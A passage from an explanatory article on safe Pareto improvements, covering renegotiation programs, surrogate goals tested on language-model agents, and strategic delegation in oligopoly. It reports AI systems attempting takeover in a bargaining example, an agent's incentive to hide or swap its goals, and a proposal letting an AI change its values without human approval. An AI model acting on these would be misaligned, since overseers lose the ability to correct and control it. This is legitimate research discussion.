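5. If they give different results, play this player's part of the original outcome.

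If both drivers default to "always dare", step 2 produces a crash. If both functions replace a crash with (3, 3), both programs then swerve. The programs don't simulate each other forever, because step 1 only inspects the other program's form and step 2 runs only the defaults, which the paper assumes will finish.

If all players add the same renegotiation function to their programs, the result is an SPI whatever the defaults are, because the function never replaces an outcome with one that is worse for anybody.

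The new outcome can still involve conflict. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda, two AI systems negotiate over the values of a more powerful successor. One demands a 50% share for its own values. The other demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. Under their renegotiation programs, the systems keep these incompatible demands but agree that each will attempt a takeover without any doomsday device.

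### Why each player prefers to renegotiate

A driver might worry that being willing to renegotiate will weaken her bargaining position. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé therefore assume that players are certain nobody will punish them for it. If two programs don't reach a renegotiated outcome, each must respond to a renegotiation program exactly as it would to that program's default. For example, a program that swerves against "always dare" must also swerve against a renegotiation program whose default is "always dare".

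Driver 1 can then take any program she was going to submit and make it the default of a renegotiation program. The effect on her payoff depends on driver 2's program:

| Driver 2's program | What happens | Driver 1's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Does not renegotiate | It responds to her program as it would to her default | Unchanged |
| Renegotiates to a different outcome | Both programs play the default outcome | Unchanged |
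| Renegotiates to the same outcome | Both programs play the new outcome | At least as high |

A player is never worse off if she renegotiates, so she doesn't need to know how likely each case is. In some cases she is indifferent, and the paper assumes that indifferent players renegotiate because it gives them more chances to coordinate.

This result doesn't solve the selection problem. If driver 1's function replaces a crash with (5, 1) and driver 2's replaces it with (1, 5), the functions don't match and the drivers crash.

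### Accepting more than one outcome

To make agreement easier, each player can instead submit a set of acceptable outcomes for each default outcome. If the players' sets overlap, a shared selection rule picks an outcome from the overlap that no other outcome there improves on. If the sets don't overlap, the programs play the default outcome.

Suppose that after a crash, driver 1 accepts any outcome in which driver 2 gets at most 1. Her set contains her favourite, (5, 1), as well as (2, 1) and (1, 1), which the programs can produce on average with a shared lottery. If driver 2 would accept anything, the rule picks (5, 1). If he accepts only outcomes in which she gets at most 1, the rule picks (1, 1). With the larger set, she avoids a crash in the second case and still gets 5 in the first.

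Adding an outcome can still hurt the player who adds it. Suppose driver 1 accepts only outcomes that give driver 2 at most 0, while driver 2 accepts those that give driver 1 at most 2. The rule picks (2, 0). If driver 1 adds (1, 1) to her set, the rule might pick that instead and leave her with 1. The paper therefore lets each player's set depend on how the other player renegotiates, so that driver 1 can add an outcome only where it doesn't hurt her.

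The players also have to agree on a selection rule, just as they have to agree on a programming language. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé argue that nobody has a reason to fight over which rule they use. The players can get the outcome one rule would have picked under any other rule, by submitting sets that contain only that outcome. A driver who faces an unfavourable rule can therefore compensate by changing her set.

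### The guaranteed payoff

In Chicken, the efficient (unimprovable) outcomes are (5, 1), (1, 5), (3, 3) and lotteries between them. Each driver's lowest payoff among these outcomes is 1. The paper calls this pair of lowest payoffs, (1, 1), the Pareto meet minimum. Its main theorem gives conditions under which both players are willing to use programs that guarantee them at least these payoffs.

The proof starts from any programs the players might otherwise submit and the outcome those programs would reach. Each player then adds outcomes that meet two conditions:

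- **For the other player:** the payoff equals the guaranteed payoff, or the old payoff if that was higher.
- **For the player who adds them:** the payoff is at least the guaranteed payoff and at least the old payoff.

If the drivers would have crashed, driver 1 adds the outcomes from (1, 1) to (5, 1) and driver 2 adds those from (1, 1) to (1, 5), so both add (1, 1). If they would have reached (2, 0), driver 1 adds the outcomes from (2, 1) to (5, 1), so she still gets at least 2.

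If driver 2 accepts none of the outcomes driver 1 has added, driver 1's payoff doesn't change. If driver 2 accepts some, the overlap gains only outcomes at least as good for both drivers as the old one. The theorem requires a selection rule that never makes anyone worse off when the players add such outcomes, so driver 1 does at least as well as before. The same argument applies to driver 2.

If both drivers have extended their sets, each gets at least 1 instead of a possible −9. If one driver were to get less than 1, their additions would share an outcome that raises that driver to 1 without hurting the other, and the rule would not have passed over that outcome.

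The theorem also requires driver 1 to be certain that if she extends her set in this way, driver 2's program will either leave his set unchanged or add some of the same outcomes. The paper's justification is that she has added nothing that benefits him at her expense, so he has no reason to respond by accepting less.

A driver can already guarantee herself 1 by always swerving, but then she can never get more than 3. If both drivers use the extended programs, she can demand 5 and still guarantee herself 1 on average. No single outcome in Chicken gives both drivers 1, so the programs have to produce (1, 1) as the average of a lottery in which the drivers crash with probability 1/6 and otherwise both swerve.

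The guarantee can also be worthless. In the Demand Game, invading an unarmed country gives the invader 5 and the victim −5. This outcome is efficient because no other outcome gives the invader as much, so the lowest efficient payoff for each country is −5, which is less than the −3 from war. If each country had only the two armed actions, the guarantee would be 0.

Other researchers had reached the same minimum in different ways. It is the minimum payoff in Rabin's result about players who talk before bargaining. Macé and colleagues also mention a procedure that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and decision theory, proposed in 2013. It guarantees the same payoffs when everyone uses it, but he didn't prove that each player would choose to use it.

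### Why the guarantee goes no higher

Both drivers would prefer (3, 3) to (1, 1), so driver 1 might consider accepting (3, 3) after a crash as well. Suppose she thinks driver 2 has submitted one of two programs. The soft one accepts (5, 1) from a driver who never accepts anything better for him, but insists on (3, 3) if she would accept that. The firm one always insists on (3, 3) and otherwise falls back to (1, 1). Her payoffs are then:

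| | Driver 2's program is soft | Driver 2's program is firm |
|---|---|---|
| Driver 1 refuses (3, 3) | 5 | 1 |
| Driver 1 accepts (3, 3) | 3 | 3 |

If driver 1 thinks driver 2 is more likely to use the soft program than the firm one, she does better on average by refusing (3, 3). If driver 2 believes the same about her, both refuse and get 1 each. Drivers with other beliefs might well agree on (3, 3), but a theorem that covers all the beliefs the paper allows can't guarantee them more than 1 each.

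Several rounds of renegotiation don't raise the guarantee either, even if every round must make both players better off. A driver who expects the other to make a large concession at the end will concede as little as possible in each round. If ten rounds each add 0.01 to both payoffs, the drivers end up with 1.1 each. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé prove that for any fixed number of rounds, players can have beliefs that leave them arbitrarily close to the guaranteed payoffs. The result covers games, such as Chicken, in which at most one player can get their best payoff.

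### Whether a milder conflict makes players tougher

Macé and colleagues explain the guarantee with an example of two nations that must divide a territory worth 100 or fight a war that costs each 50. Each nation commits to a bargaining strategy and separately proposes a milder outcome to replace the war. Each nation will use the same strategy whether or not the other agrees to the replacement. The replacement makes no difference if the bargaining succeeds, and it leaves both nations better off if the bargaining fails.

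But the nations choose their strategies knowing that a failure may harm them less, so they may take more risks, as insured people do. Economists call this moral hazard. In Chicken, if both drivers know that their programs will turn any crash into (1, 1), daring gives a driver 5 rather than 3 when the other swerves, and both moves give her 1 when the other dares. Daring is then never worse than swerving, so both drivers may submit "always dare" and get 1 each. If they would have played the mixed equilibrium without renegotiation, they would have got 8/3 each, so renegotiation has left both worse off by changing which programs they submit, even though it improves on the crash those programs would otherwise cause.

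A player who expects this might refuse to take part in an SPI unless the other side's demands stay the same. DiGiovanni describes two versions of this requirement:

- **Participation independence:** a player makes the same demands as if the other side had not taken part in the SPI.
- **Foreknowledge independence:** a player makes the same demands as if she had known, before choosing them, that the other side would not take part.

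A party that demands 60% of a resource whether or not the other side participates satisfies participation independence. But it violates foreknowledge independence if it would have demanded only 50% had it known in advance that the other side would refuse. The drivers who submit "always dare" because they count on renegotiation also satisfy the first condition but violate the second.

The argument for participation independence is that, under it, joining the SPI leaves the other side's bargaining position no worse than refusing to join would. In the paper's setting, participation independence and the conditions on beliefs are enough to make each player want to renegotiate. But the Chicken example shows that both players can still end up worse off than if renegotiation had been impossible.

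Foreknowledge independence would prevent this. It would also keep the player's demands no higher than they would be without an SPI, so conflict with opponents who never use SPIs would be no more likely. DiGiovanni reports that some researchers consider foreknowledge independence important, but the exact argument for requiring it is unclear.

Both requirements are hard to check because they concern what a player would have done in other circumstances. Program games make participation independence easy to verify, since each player can read how the other's program responds to every possible opponent. But players can't tell from the code which program its owner would have written if renegotiation had been impossible.

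Changed instructions also reduce the temptation to demand more. In the Demand Game, the commissions choose the demands and are still paid as if a clash meant war, so they have no reason to raise them. However, a parliament could respond to the lower risk by appointing a more aggressive commission.

### Opponents who punish or exploit renegotiation

The theorems assume that players are certain nobody will punish renegotiation. In Chicken, renegotiating can be worthwhile even if a driver has some doubt. Suppose driver 1 plans to use "always dare" as her default. If driver 2 would swerve against "always dare" but dare against any renegotiation program, renegotiating lowers her payoff from 5 to −9, a loss of 14. If he would also renegotiate and their defaults would lead to a crash, it raises her payoff from −9 to 1, a gain of 10. She should renegotiate if she thinks the second case is more than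 1.4 times as likely as the first.

DiGiovanni's agenda gives a reason not to expect opponents to punish SPI use by bargaining harder. Driver 1 can make the offer of (1, 1) conditional on the opponent not doing this. An opponent who bargained harder to get a better deal would then lose the offer, which would defeat the purpose.

This reasoning assumes that opponents respond to the details of her program. The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda credits James Faville and Lukas Finnveden with the objection that opponents may prefer to respond only to rough facts, such as whether she uses SPIs at all. Responding to every detail might make them easier to exploit. An opponent who bargains harder against all SPI users would do so against her even though her offer was conditional.

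Finnveden also found a problem with the paper's programs. They offer the guaranteed payoff to any opponent whose program uses the same kind of renegotiation, however hard that program bargains. Suppose driver 2 would have accepted (5, 1) after a crash, because refusing would have left him with −9. Once driver 1's program offers (1, 1) as a fallback, he gets 1 whether he accepts (5, 1) or refuses it, so he may as well refuse and hold out for more. Driver 1 then gets 1 instead of 5. This undermines the claim that driver 2 has no reason to respond to driver 1's extended set by accepting less.

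DiGiovanni now thinks the programs need reworking. The likely fix is to make the fallback conditional, so that driver 2 loses it if it makes him less willing to accept (5, 1). This appears straightforward, but DiGiovanni has not yet formally confirmed that it works.

Macé and colleagues have also become less confident about the conditions on beliefs. They called these conditions mild in their 2024 summary, but arguably strong when they revised it in July 2026.

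### Committing before the other side can check

The paper also assumes that the players commit simultaneously and independently. Each must believe that her own choice is almost no evidence about the other's, or must ignore that evidence. This may not hold for drivers who reason alike. If driver 1 expects driver 2 to reach the same conclusion as she does, her refusing (3, 3) is evidence that he will refuse it too, which makes refusing less attractive.

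Commitments made at different times create another problem. In the first section's example, two AI systems each lock in a demand for 60% of a resource. Each could instead promise to drop its demand if it discovers an incompatible one. But each might fear that the other would exploit this promise by demanding more, and so prefer an unconditional demand.

A renegotiation program partly avoids this dilemma, because it keeps the demand and changes only what happens after a clash. But a party that has locked in an unconditional demand can't add renegotiation later. The agenda calls this kind of mistake SPI lock-out, and warns that AI systems or the people overseeing them could make it by committing too hastily.

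Who commits first may also matter. DiGiovanni reports that in unpublished work, the main argument for renegotiation didn't seem to depend on simultaneous commitments, but he wants to check this more carefully. If SPIs turn out to be harder to motivate once one side has committed, a party that waits too long could lose the chance to adopt one. Moving first is also risky, because deciding to use a renegotiation program could reveal private information to the other side, such as how much the first party fears a conflict.

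DiGiovanni thinks advanced AI systems will probably use SPIs without special encouragement, but he isn't certain enough to rely on it. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore plans to test whether current models recommend irreversible commitments without first considering safer alternatives.

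## Surrogate goals: redirecting threats

Renegotiation programs help only when both sides submit one. A principal who mainly fears threats can do something similar alone by giving the delegate a surrogate goal, an extra goal that the principal doesn't share and that gives other parties something harmless to threaten. If someone carries out a threat against that goal, the principal loses nothing. Adding a surrogate goal is at least approximately a unilateral SPI, like player 1's new instructions to her robot in the Complicated Temptation Game.

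### The platinum sphere

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces the idea to unpublished work that Oesterheld did there in 2016. Baumann named the idea in 2017 in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*. Yudkowsky independently considered something similar.

Baumann imagines a woman who wants money but cares more about staying alive, so an extortionist can threaten to kill her unless she pays. She therefore changes her goals so that she also cares intensely that no platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across ever exists. The extortionist can now threaten to make such a sphere instead. She may still pay, because the sphere would horrify her. But if she refuses and he carries out the threat, she survives.

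People can't easily decide to care about platinum, so Baumann thinks the idea suits AI systems better. His one possible human example, which he calls debatable, is that some people react to flag burning almost as if it harmed the country itself.

A useful surrogate threat has to be about as hard for the threatener to carry out as the original. The sphere is a poor substitute for murder in this respect. If solid, it would weigh almost 900 kg and cost tens of millions of dollars, so few extortionists could credibly threaten to make one, and most would go on threatening to kill.

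### A threat game

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Alice wants Bob to leave a local market, and Bob has handed the decision to an AI agent. Alice threatens to spend $100 on negative ads about Bob's business unless he leaves. Bob responds by telling his agent to care just as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money as about the ads, which would cost her the same amount.

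Suppose that leaving the market would cost Bob $300 and earn Alice $200, and that the ads would cost Bob $1,000 in lost sales:

| Outcome | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's agent concedes | 200 | −300 |
| The agent refuses and Alice runs the ads | −100 | −1,000 |
| The agent refuses and Alice burns the money | −100 | 0 |

The agent might refuse because it suspects a bluff or doesn't want to encourage more threats. Suppose it concedes to the ad threat 60% of the time, and Alice always carries out the threat if it refuses. Her average payoff is then 0.6 × 200 − 0.4 × 100 = 80, and Bob's is −0.6 × 300 − 0.4 × 1,000 = −580.

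If Alice threatens to burn the money instead and the agent still concedes 60% of the time, she again gets 80 on average, but Bob's average loss falls by 400 to 180. The entire reduction comes from the cases where the agent refuses. Bob still leaves the market as often as before, so a surrogate goal doesn't protect him from extortion. Baumann suggests combining surrogate goals with other defences.

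Alice chooses which threat to make, so the agent's response to burning has to match its response to the ads:

| How often the agent concedes to burning | Alice's average payoff | Bob's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | −150 |
| 60% | 80 | −180 |
| 70% | 110 | −210 |

At 50%, Alice does better with the ads, so Bob's surrogate goal achieves nothing. At 70%, she is willing to switch, but other people may start making threats too. Suppose a second competitor would also gain $200 if Bob left, but would have to spend $350 on ads to do the same damage. At 60%, the threat is worth $120 − $140 = −$20 to this competitor, so they leave Bob alone. At 70%, threatening to burn $350 is worth $140 − $105 = $35, and Bob loses another $210 on average.

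At exactly 60%, Alice has no reason to prefer either threat and might still choose the ads. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest making the agent slightly less willing to concede to the original threat, but this also changes how the agent treats a threatener who never notices the surrogate goal.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda instead allows the surrogate threat to be slightly cheaper. If the agent treats a threat to burn $95 like a threat to buy $100 of ads, Alice gets 82 from threatening to burn money and 80 from threatening ads. Bob's average loss stays at 180. The agenda calls a policy concession-equivalent if the agent concedes equally often to a surrogate threat and to an equally credible original threat whose cost to the threatener is a fixed multiple of the surrogate's. The agent doesn't need to care about burned money in any deeper sense, as long as it responds this way.

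### Leaving everything else unchanged

Baumann calls a surrogate goal threatener-neutral if it makes threats neither more nor less attractive. A goal that makes threats more attractive invites extortion, as the second competitor shows. If it makes them less attractive, threateners have a reason to punish anyone who adopts it. They would target what the principal originally cared about, because only that could deter her before she adopts the surrogate goal.

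This distinguishes a surrogate goal from a commitment never to give in, which would take away Alice's chance of getting the market. Like the parliaments in the Demand Game, Bob doesn't have to estimate how the bargaining would go by default. He would have to if he offered Alice a fixed payment to leave him alone.

Neutrality is hard to maintain as circumstances change. For instance, better mining could make platinum spheres cheap. Baumann therefore suggests a rule that assigns a suitable surrogate goal to each situation. Burning money comes close to such a rule, because the agent can match the amount burned to the cost of the original threat.

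The new goal must also not distract the agent from its ordinary work. Oesterheld and colleagues mention the risk that Bob's agent might waste resources campaigning against art installations in which people burn banknotes. One remedy is to choose something so rare that it comes up only in threats. Another is to make the goal dormant, so that the agent has it only when someone makes a threat. The agent must then tell threats from ordinary offers to trade, which Baumann considers quite difficult.

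A threatener might also attack both goals at once. If the surrogate goal were to prevent murders, a death threat would target both it and the original goal. Even if the goals were unrelated, Alice might threaten both to run the ads and to burn money to put more pressure on the agent. Baumann's partial remedy is a surrogate goal with no upper limit, so that a threatener who wants to raise the stakes can just threaten to burn more money.

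### Surrogate goals in language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether agents built on language models can meet these conditions. They used 101 scenarios, which GPT-4 drafted and people checked twice. In one, a fraudulent company called ScamCo wants a restaurant owner named David to buy a listing in its online directory. In the default version, it threatens to spend money spreading damaging rumours about him. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. Each scenario also has a version with a pointless threat, such as spending the money on baking pineapple pizzas.

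The model had to recommend either giving in or refusing. In early trials, some models never gave in, which would have made it trivial to treat different threats equally. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as much as to real ones. The researchers therefore told the models that giving in is sometimes rational and that they should ignore threats that don't harm the user.

They compared four methods:

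- A simple prompt explains surrogate goals and tells the model to treat the burning of $1,000 exactly like $1,000 spent on harming the user.
- Fine-tuning trains the model further on examples. In the basic version, these pair each surrogate threat with the model's own earlier responses to the matching default threat.
- A three-step scaffold, meaning code that calls the model several times, first asks whether the scenario contains a surrogate threat. If so, the model rewrites it as the corresponding default threat. In a new conversation, the model then responds to the rewritten scenario.
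- The fourth method uses the same scaffold, with a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

The scaffold uses separate conversations so that the model always decides without information that the threat was harmless. With that information, the model might be less likely to give in. If detection and rewriting were perfect, the model would be certain to treat both kinds of threat alike.

The models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, all at least two years old when the paper appeared in April 2026. For each scenario, the researchers used 20 responses to estimate how often the original model gave in to the default threat. They did the same for the modified model and the surrogate threat, squared the difference between the two rates, and averaged the squares over the scenarios. Rates of 60% and 50%, for example, give a squared difference of 0.01.

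Chance alone would produce much larger values. If a model gives in half the time, two sets of 20 responses from it have an average squared difference of 0.025, equivalent to a shift of about 16 percentage points. The researchers subtract an estimate of this noise, so a method that works well can score slightly below zero.

| Test | Simple prompt | Fine-tuning | Three-step scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
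| Matches the default response to surrogate threats | Much worse than the others | Best | Close second |
| Leaves responses to default threats unchanged | Poor | Very good | Very good |
| Doesn't give in more to pointless threats | Varies by model | Generally good | Good |
| Change in decisions about burning money without a threat | Just over 5 points, or over 10 if the model can't reason first | About 9 points | At most 1 to 5 points, depending on the model |
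| Effect on general ability tests | Sometimes a large drop | Little or none | Little or none |

Oesterheld and colleagues favour the scaffold overall because it has the fewest side effects. If the scaffold's first step finds no surrogate threat, the model receives the original text and answers as usual. This safeguard mattered most in a separate set of 1,216 scenarios where money might burn but nobody makes a threat. The simple prompt also made Claude 3 Opus much worse on general ability tests, mostly because it refused more often, while GPT-4's scores didn't fall.

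The scaffold worked less well with GPT-3.5, which refused so many rewriting tasks that only 55 of the 101 scenarios produced usable results. The wording of the instructions also affected the results, just as the name of a game affects how people play it. Some models took "burning money" to mean wasting it and gave in to pointless threats until the researchers clarified the phrase.

No threatener took part in the experiment, so it shows that a model can be made to give in about equally often to both kinds of threat, but not that a threatener would switch to the harmless one. The models also had only two options. A real agent might answer negative ads with positive ones, and it isn't clear what the equivalent response to burning money would be. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that future tests could measure how much other agents extract with each kind of threat.

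### Whether the threatener believes it

Alice has no reason to threaten something she thinks Bob's agent doesn't care about. If she thinks the surrogate goal is fake, she will threaten to run the ads instead. Baumann points out that this leaves Bob no worse off than before, because his agent still cares about the ads and responds to that threat as usual.

Even a small doubt can deter Alice from threatening to burn money. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent will ignore any such threat, she expects it to concede 54% of the time. Threatening to burn $100 is then worth 108 − 46 = 62 to her, less than the 80 she gets from the ads.

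The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda suggests compensating threateners for this risk by making the surrogate threat cheaper. If the agent treats burning $60 like spending $100 on ads, the surrogate threat is worth 108 − 27.6 = 80.4 to Alice, just enough to make her switch. But the second competitor can now threaten to burn $210 instead of threatening to spend $350 on ads. Even with the same doubt, this threat is worth about 11 on average to the competitor, so Bob faces a threat he would otherwise have avoided.

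In a 2018 follow-up, *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann discusses a deeper problem. People infer what others want largely from what they do. Someone who keeps avoiding danger clearly wants to live, but an agent with a well-designed surrogate goal never acts on it unless somebody makes a threat, so its ordinary behavior doesn't reveal the goal. Bob's agent could prove that it has the goal by spending money to stop banknotes from burning, but then the goal would interfere with its work.

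Observers also judge individuals by the group they belong to. In a fist fight, people aim for the face because everyone dislikes being hit there, and they wouldn't believe an opponent who claimed to mind a light tap on the chest more. A surrogate goal might therefore have to spread through much of a population before threateners took it seriously. Baumann thinks this may partly explain why we rarely see surrogate goals.

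AI systems may have better ways to prove their sincerity. A threatener might be able to run a faithful simulation of the agent, or developers could make its goals visible to everyone. But once an agent has a surrogate goal, it has a reason to hide the goal, because revealing it invites threats. Baumann therefore recommends announcing the goal before adopting it, or building it in from the start.

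### When the original threat still pays more

A threatener who fully believes in the surrogate goal may still prefer the original threat. Suppose Alice knows that the ads would also bring her new customers worth $30. Running them would cost her only $70 overall, so threatening to run them is worth 120 − 28 = 92 to her, compared with 80 for threatening to burn $100. Bob can't correct for this if he doesn't know about the customers.

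Bob could make the surrogate threat easier to carry out as a precaution. A slight difference would be enough if the threatener had no private information. If she does, a larger difference deflects more threats but weakens Bob's bargaining position. Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, models this problem for a threatener who privately knows how carrying out each threat would affect her reputation or how third parties would react. A companion note, *Surrogate goals under uncertainty* (Baumann, 2019), models the separate problem that each side is uncertain about the other, even when both know how uncertain they are.

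The original threat may also have effects that the surrogate can't reproduce. A punch can knock someone unconscious and end the fight, but a tap on the chest can't. Similarly, negative ads might weaken Bob's business so much that he can't resist Alice's next demand. His agent would have to behave as if burning money had weakened him too, and Alice would have to believe that the agent would do this.

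Another difficulty is that one threat can affect several people. A threat to kill someone, for example, also puts pressure on her relatives. If each member of the family adopts a different surrogate goal, a threat against one of these goals puts pressure on only one person, so an extortionist may prefer the death threat. If they all adopt the same goal, each may lose resources to threats that would otherwise have affected only the others. Baumann proposes that similar original goals should have similar surrogate goals, but he doesn't know how a large population could agree on such a scheme.

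### Whether the agent stays committed

Surrogate goals also create the moral hazard described in the previous section. If Bob secretly told his agent to always refuse, his average loss would fall from 180 to 0, while Alice would lose $100 every time she made the threat. If she expects him to do this, she will go back to threatening ads.

The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests in its agenda that the order of decisions could prevent this. If the agent receives the surrogate goal before it decides how to bargain, it has a reason to take the threat seriously, like the commissions that are still paid as if a clash were war. Bob has no such reason if he sets the policy himself. The Center also asks whether handing everything over to an agent with a surrogate goal could reassure other parties, who might only have to check the agent's goals instead of working out how it would have bargained without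 the surrogate goal.

However, the agent may not keep the surrogate goal. Baumann reports Yudkowsky's objection that an agent with a surrogate goal has a reason to adopt another one. An agent that now dreads platinum spheres could protect itself by giving its successor another meaningless goal, or it could remove its concern about spheres so that nobody can exploit it. If Alice expects either change, she has little reason to threaten the current surrogate goal.

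Baumann replies that the agent could also care about keeping its goals as they are. He admits it isn't clear how to arrange this, because an agent that can never change its goals might be unable to make other useful changes. He also thinks the problem doesn't arise for agents that follow updateless decision theory, which chooses the best overall policy instead of the best action at each moment. Such an agent could take surrogate threats seriously as part of its policy without changing what it wants. The three-step scaffold doesn't change the underlying model's goals either, although whoever runs the code could still switch the scaffold off.

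Rules meant to keep AI systems safe could stop an agent from adopting a surrogate goal. The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda gives the example of developers who forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems had killed everyone who could approve the change, the AI could no longer adopt a surrogate goal to limit further conflict. The agenda proposes an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't reach any humans, which it says should add very little risk. However, the AI would have to judge whether a change in its values qualified.

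## Human delegates: what a contract with an agent can commit

Many delegates are people, such as managers, lawyers and sports agents. A contract can change what they earn from each outcome, but it can't remove their other interests, and the principal may be able to change the contract in private. Economists use the term "strategic delegation" for the use of such contracts to influence an opponent, and most of their models are about firms whose owners hire managers.

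### Paying a manager to sell too much

Suppose two firms make the same product and choose their outputs at the same time, which economists call Cournot competition. The price is 40 minus total output, and each unit costs 10 to make. If the firms make q₁ and q₂ units, firm 1 earns (30 − q₁ − q₂)q₁, so its best reply to q₂ is (30 − q₂)/2. In equilibrium each firm makes 10 units and earns 100.

If firm 1 could commit to an output first, as a Stackelberg leader, it would produce 15. Firm 2's best reply would be 7.5, and the profits would be 112.5 for firm 1 and 56.25 for firm 2.

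Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, showed that an owner can get the same advantage through a manager's contract, without moving first in the market. The owner pays the manager for a mix of profit and sales revenue, with weight α on profit and 1 − α on revenue. The manager then maximises

α × profit + (1 − α) × revenue = (price − 10α) × output,

and so acts as if each unit cost only 10α. With α = 1/4, the manager treats the cost as 2.5 and sells more aggressively. If firm 2's manager knows this and simply maximises profit, the two managers settle on 15 and 7.5 units, exactly the Stackelberg outputs.

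But firm 2's owner can use the same trick. When both owners choose their contracts freely, each sets α to 0.4. Each manager then makes 12 units, the price falls from 20 to 16, and each firm earns only 72. If we let the owners choose only between this contract and ordinary pay for profit, they face the following game:

| | Owner 2 pays for profit | Owner 2 adds a sales bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Owner 1 pays for profit | 100, 100 | 64, 112 |
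| Owner 1 adds a sales bonus | 112, 64 | 72, 72 |

Offering the bonus is the dominant strategy for both owners, but delegation has cost each of them 28, so this is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Their customers benefit from the lower price.

Delegation helps both owners if the managers compete on price instead. Suppose the products differ, and each firm's unit sales equal 40 minus twice its own price plus its rival's price. With a unit cost of 10, profit-maximising managers both charge 20 and earn 200 for their firms. An owner now wants the rival's manager to expect a high price, because that manager will respond by charging more. Fershtman and Judd's formula gives α = 1.14, so each owner penalises the manager slightly for revenue. Prices rise to about 20.9 and profits to about 208, at the customers' expense.

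Vickers had published a similar theory in 1985. Sklivas's *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives* (1987) also found that delegation makes firms more competitive when they choose quantities and more collusive when they choose prices.

### Discretion gives the other side something to influence

The sales bonus works only because the rival's manager is free to react to it. If firm 2's owner orders its manager to make exactly 10 units, firm 1 can't gain by being aggressive, and its best choice is also 10. Fershtman and Judd point out that owners who know the state of the market could both give such orders and earn 100 each. The sales-bonus outcome would also remain an equilibrium, but Fershtman and Judd think owners would probably avoid it because it is worse for both.

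Owners who don't know next year's demand have a reason to let their manager respond to the market instead of giving fixed orders. A manager with that freedom will also respond to the rival manager's incentives.

The parliaments in the Demand Game leave their commissions the same kind of freedom. But the owners choose new payoffs to change how both managers behave. The parliaments choose theirs so that the commissions will use their freedom as they would have anyway.

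### What visible contracts can achieve

The fall in each owner's profit from 100 to 72 depends on the kind of contract the owners can write. Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991) proved in *Observable Contracts* that when everyone knows the agents' contracts, every Pareto-optimal outcome of a game can become the unique subgame perfect equilibrium of the game with delegates. In the Cournot example, one Pareto-optimal outcome for the firms is to make 7.5 units each, which gives each a profit of 112.5.

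An owner can't reach this outcome alone by hiring a cooperative manager. Suppose firm 2 bases its manager's pay on the combined profit of both firms. The combined profit is highest when total output is 15, so this manager makes 15 units minus whatever firm 1 makes. If firm 1's manager cares only about firm 1, firm 1 makes all 15 units and earns 225, while firm 2 earns nothing. Fershtman and Judd observe that each owner wants the other's manager to be cooperative, but not their own. They add that basing a manager's pay on a rival's profits might be illegal, because it would help the firms collude.

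Owners may do better if they can revise their contracts before the managers start to compete. According to *Observable and Renegotiable Contracts as Commitments to Cooperate*, such revisions preserve the contracts' strategic value as long as the final contracts become common knowledge before competition begins. The owners can then coordinate on any market equilibrium that gives them at least the profit they would get without revisions. In the example, profits could range from 72 each to the maximum of 112.5 each. The equilibrium without revisions serves as the threat that sustains the agreement, much as (A, A) does in Geffner and colleagues' staged payments.

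### Why secrecy weakens a contract

Suppose that firm 2 can't see firm 1's contract but believes that firm 1's manager will make 15 units, so it makes 7.5. Firm 1's owner can secretly change the contract without affecting firm 2's output, so the owner should want the most profitable reply to 7.5, which is 11.25 units. That earns about 126.6, more than the 112.5 from making 15. The owner would therefore drop the sales bonus. Firm 2 can work this out too, so it has no reason to cut its output to 7.5. The only outputs consistent with this reasoning are the original 10 and 10.

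Katz (1991) argued in *Game-Playing Agents* that secret contracts can't change the Nash equilibrium outcomes of a game under two conditions. Everyone must know that some contract solves the ordinary problems between principal and agent, and the principal and agent must have the same preferences over income and effort. Katz expected these conditions to fail in most real cases. When they fail, a clause meant only to motivate the agent or share risk may also commit the agent. For example, if owners usually pay salespeople commission to keep them working hard, a rival can expect aggressive selling without reading the contracts.

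In the Demand Game, keeping the commissions' payment tables secret would have the same effect as banning armies and leaving the commissions' payoffs unchanged. Both leaders would demand the desert, so a parliament that expected to win by default would refuse to disarm.

Secret delegation may still matter in games with several Nash equilibria. Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, give an example in which player 1 can offer player 2 a split of (5, 1) or (1, 5). If player 2 rejects the offer, both get nothing. A player 2 who cares only about money will accept either offer, so player 1 offers (5, 1).

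Player 2 could instead hire an agent who earns a fee only for rejecting the low offer or accepting the high one. If player 1 can see the contract, player 1 makes the high offer, and player 2 gets 5 minus the fee and any other hiring costs. Hiring the agent is worthwhile if these costs total less than 4.

Suppose player 1 sees that player 2 has hired an agent but can't see whether the contract is tough or soft. The low offer is worth 5 to player 1 if the agent is soft and nothing if the agent is tough, while the high offer is worth 1 either way. Player 1 should make the high offer if the chance of a soft contract is below 1/5. Koçkesen and Ok argue that the chance should be far below that, because the decision to hire is itself evidence of a tough contract. They reason that nobody would pay an agent merely to accept an offer they could have accepted themselves for free.

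This doesn't contradict Katz's result, because the outcome with the high offer is already a Nash equilibrium of the game without agents. That equilibrium depends on a threat that player 2 would not want to carry out personally. The Cournot game has only one Nash equilibrium, so secret contracts cannot select a different one.

Koçkesen and Ok also assume that player 2 and the agent can't renegotiate once play has begun. If player 1 made the low offer anyway, player 2 would gain by paying the agent slightly more than the fee to accept it. Schelling's house buyer had the same problem, since the seller could pay to have the bet cancelled.

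### Experiments with managers

Huck, Müller and Normann (2004), in *Strategic delegation in experimental markets*, tested the theory with 72 students in Berlin. Each firm had an owner and a manager, who stayed together for 15 "years". At the start of each year, the two owners in a market each chose whether to pay their manager for profit alone or add a sales bonus. Both contracts became public, and the managers then chose their outputs from 16, 20, 24 and 28 units. The game had the same structure as the example above, with every output doubled.

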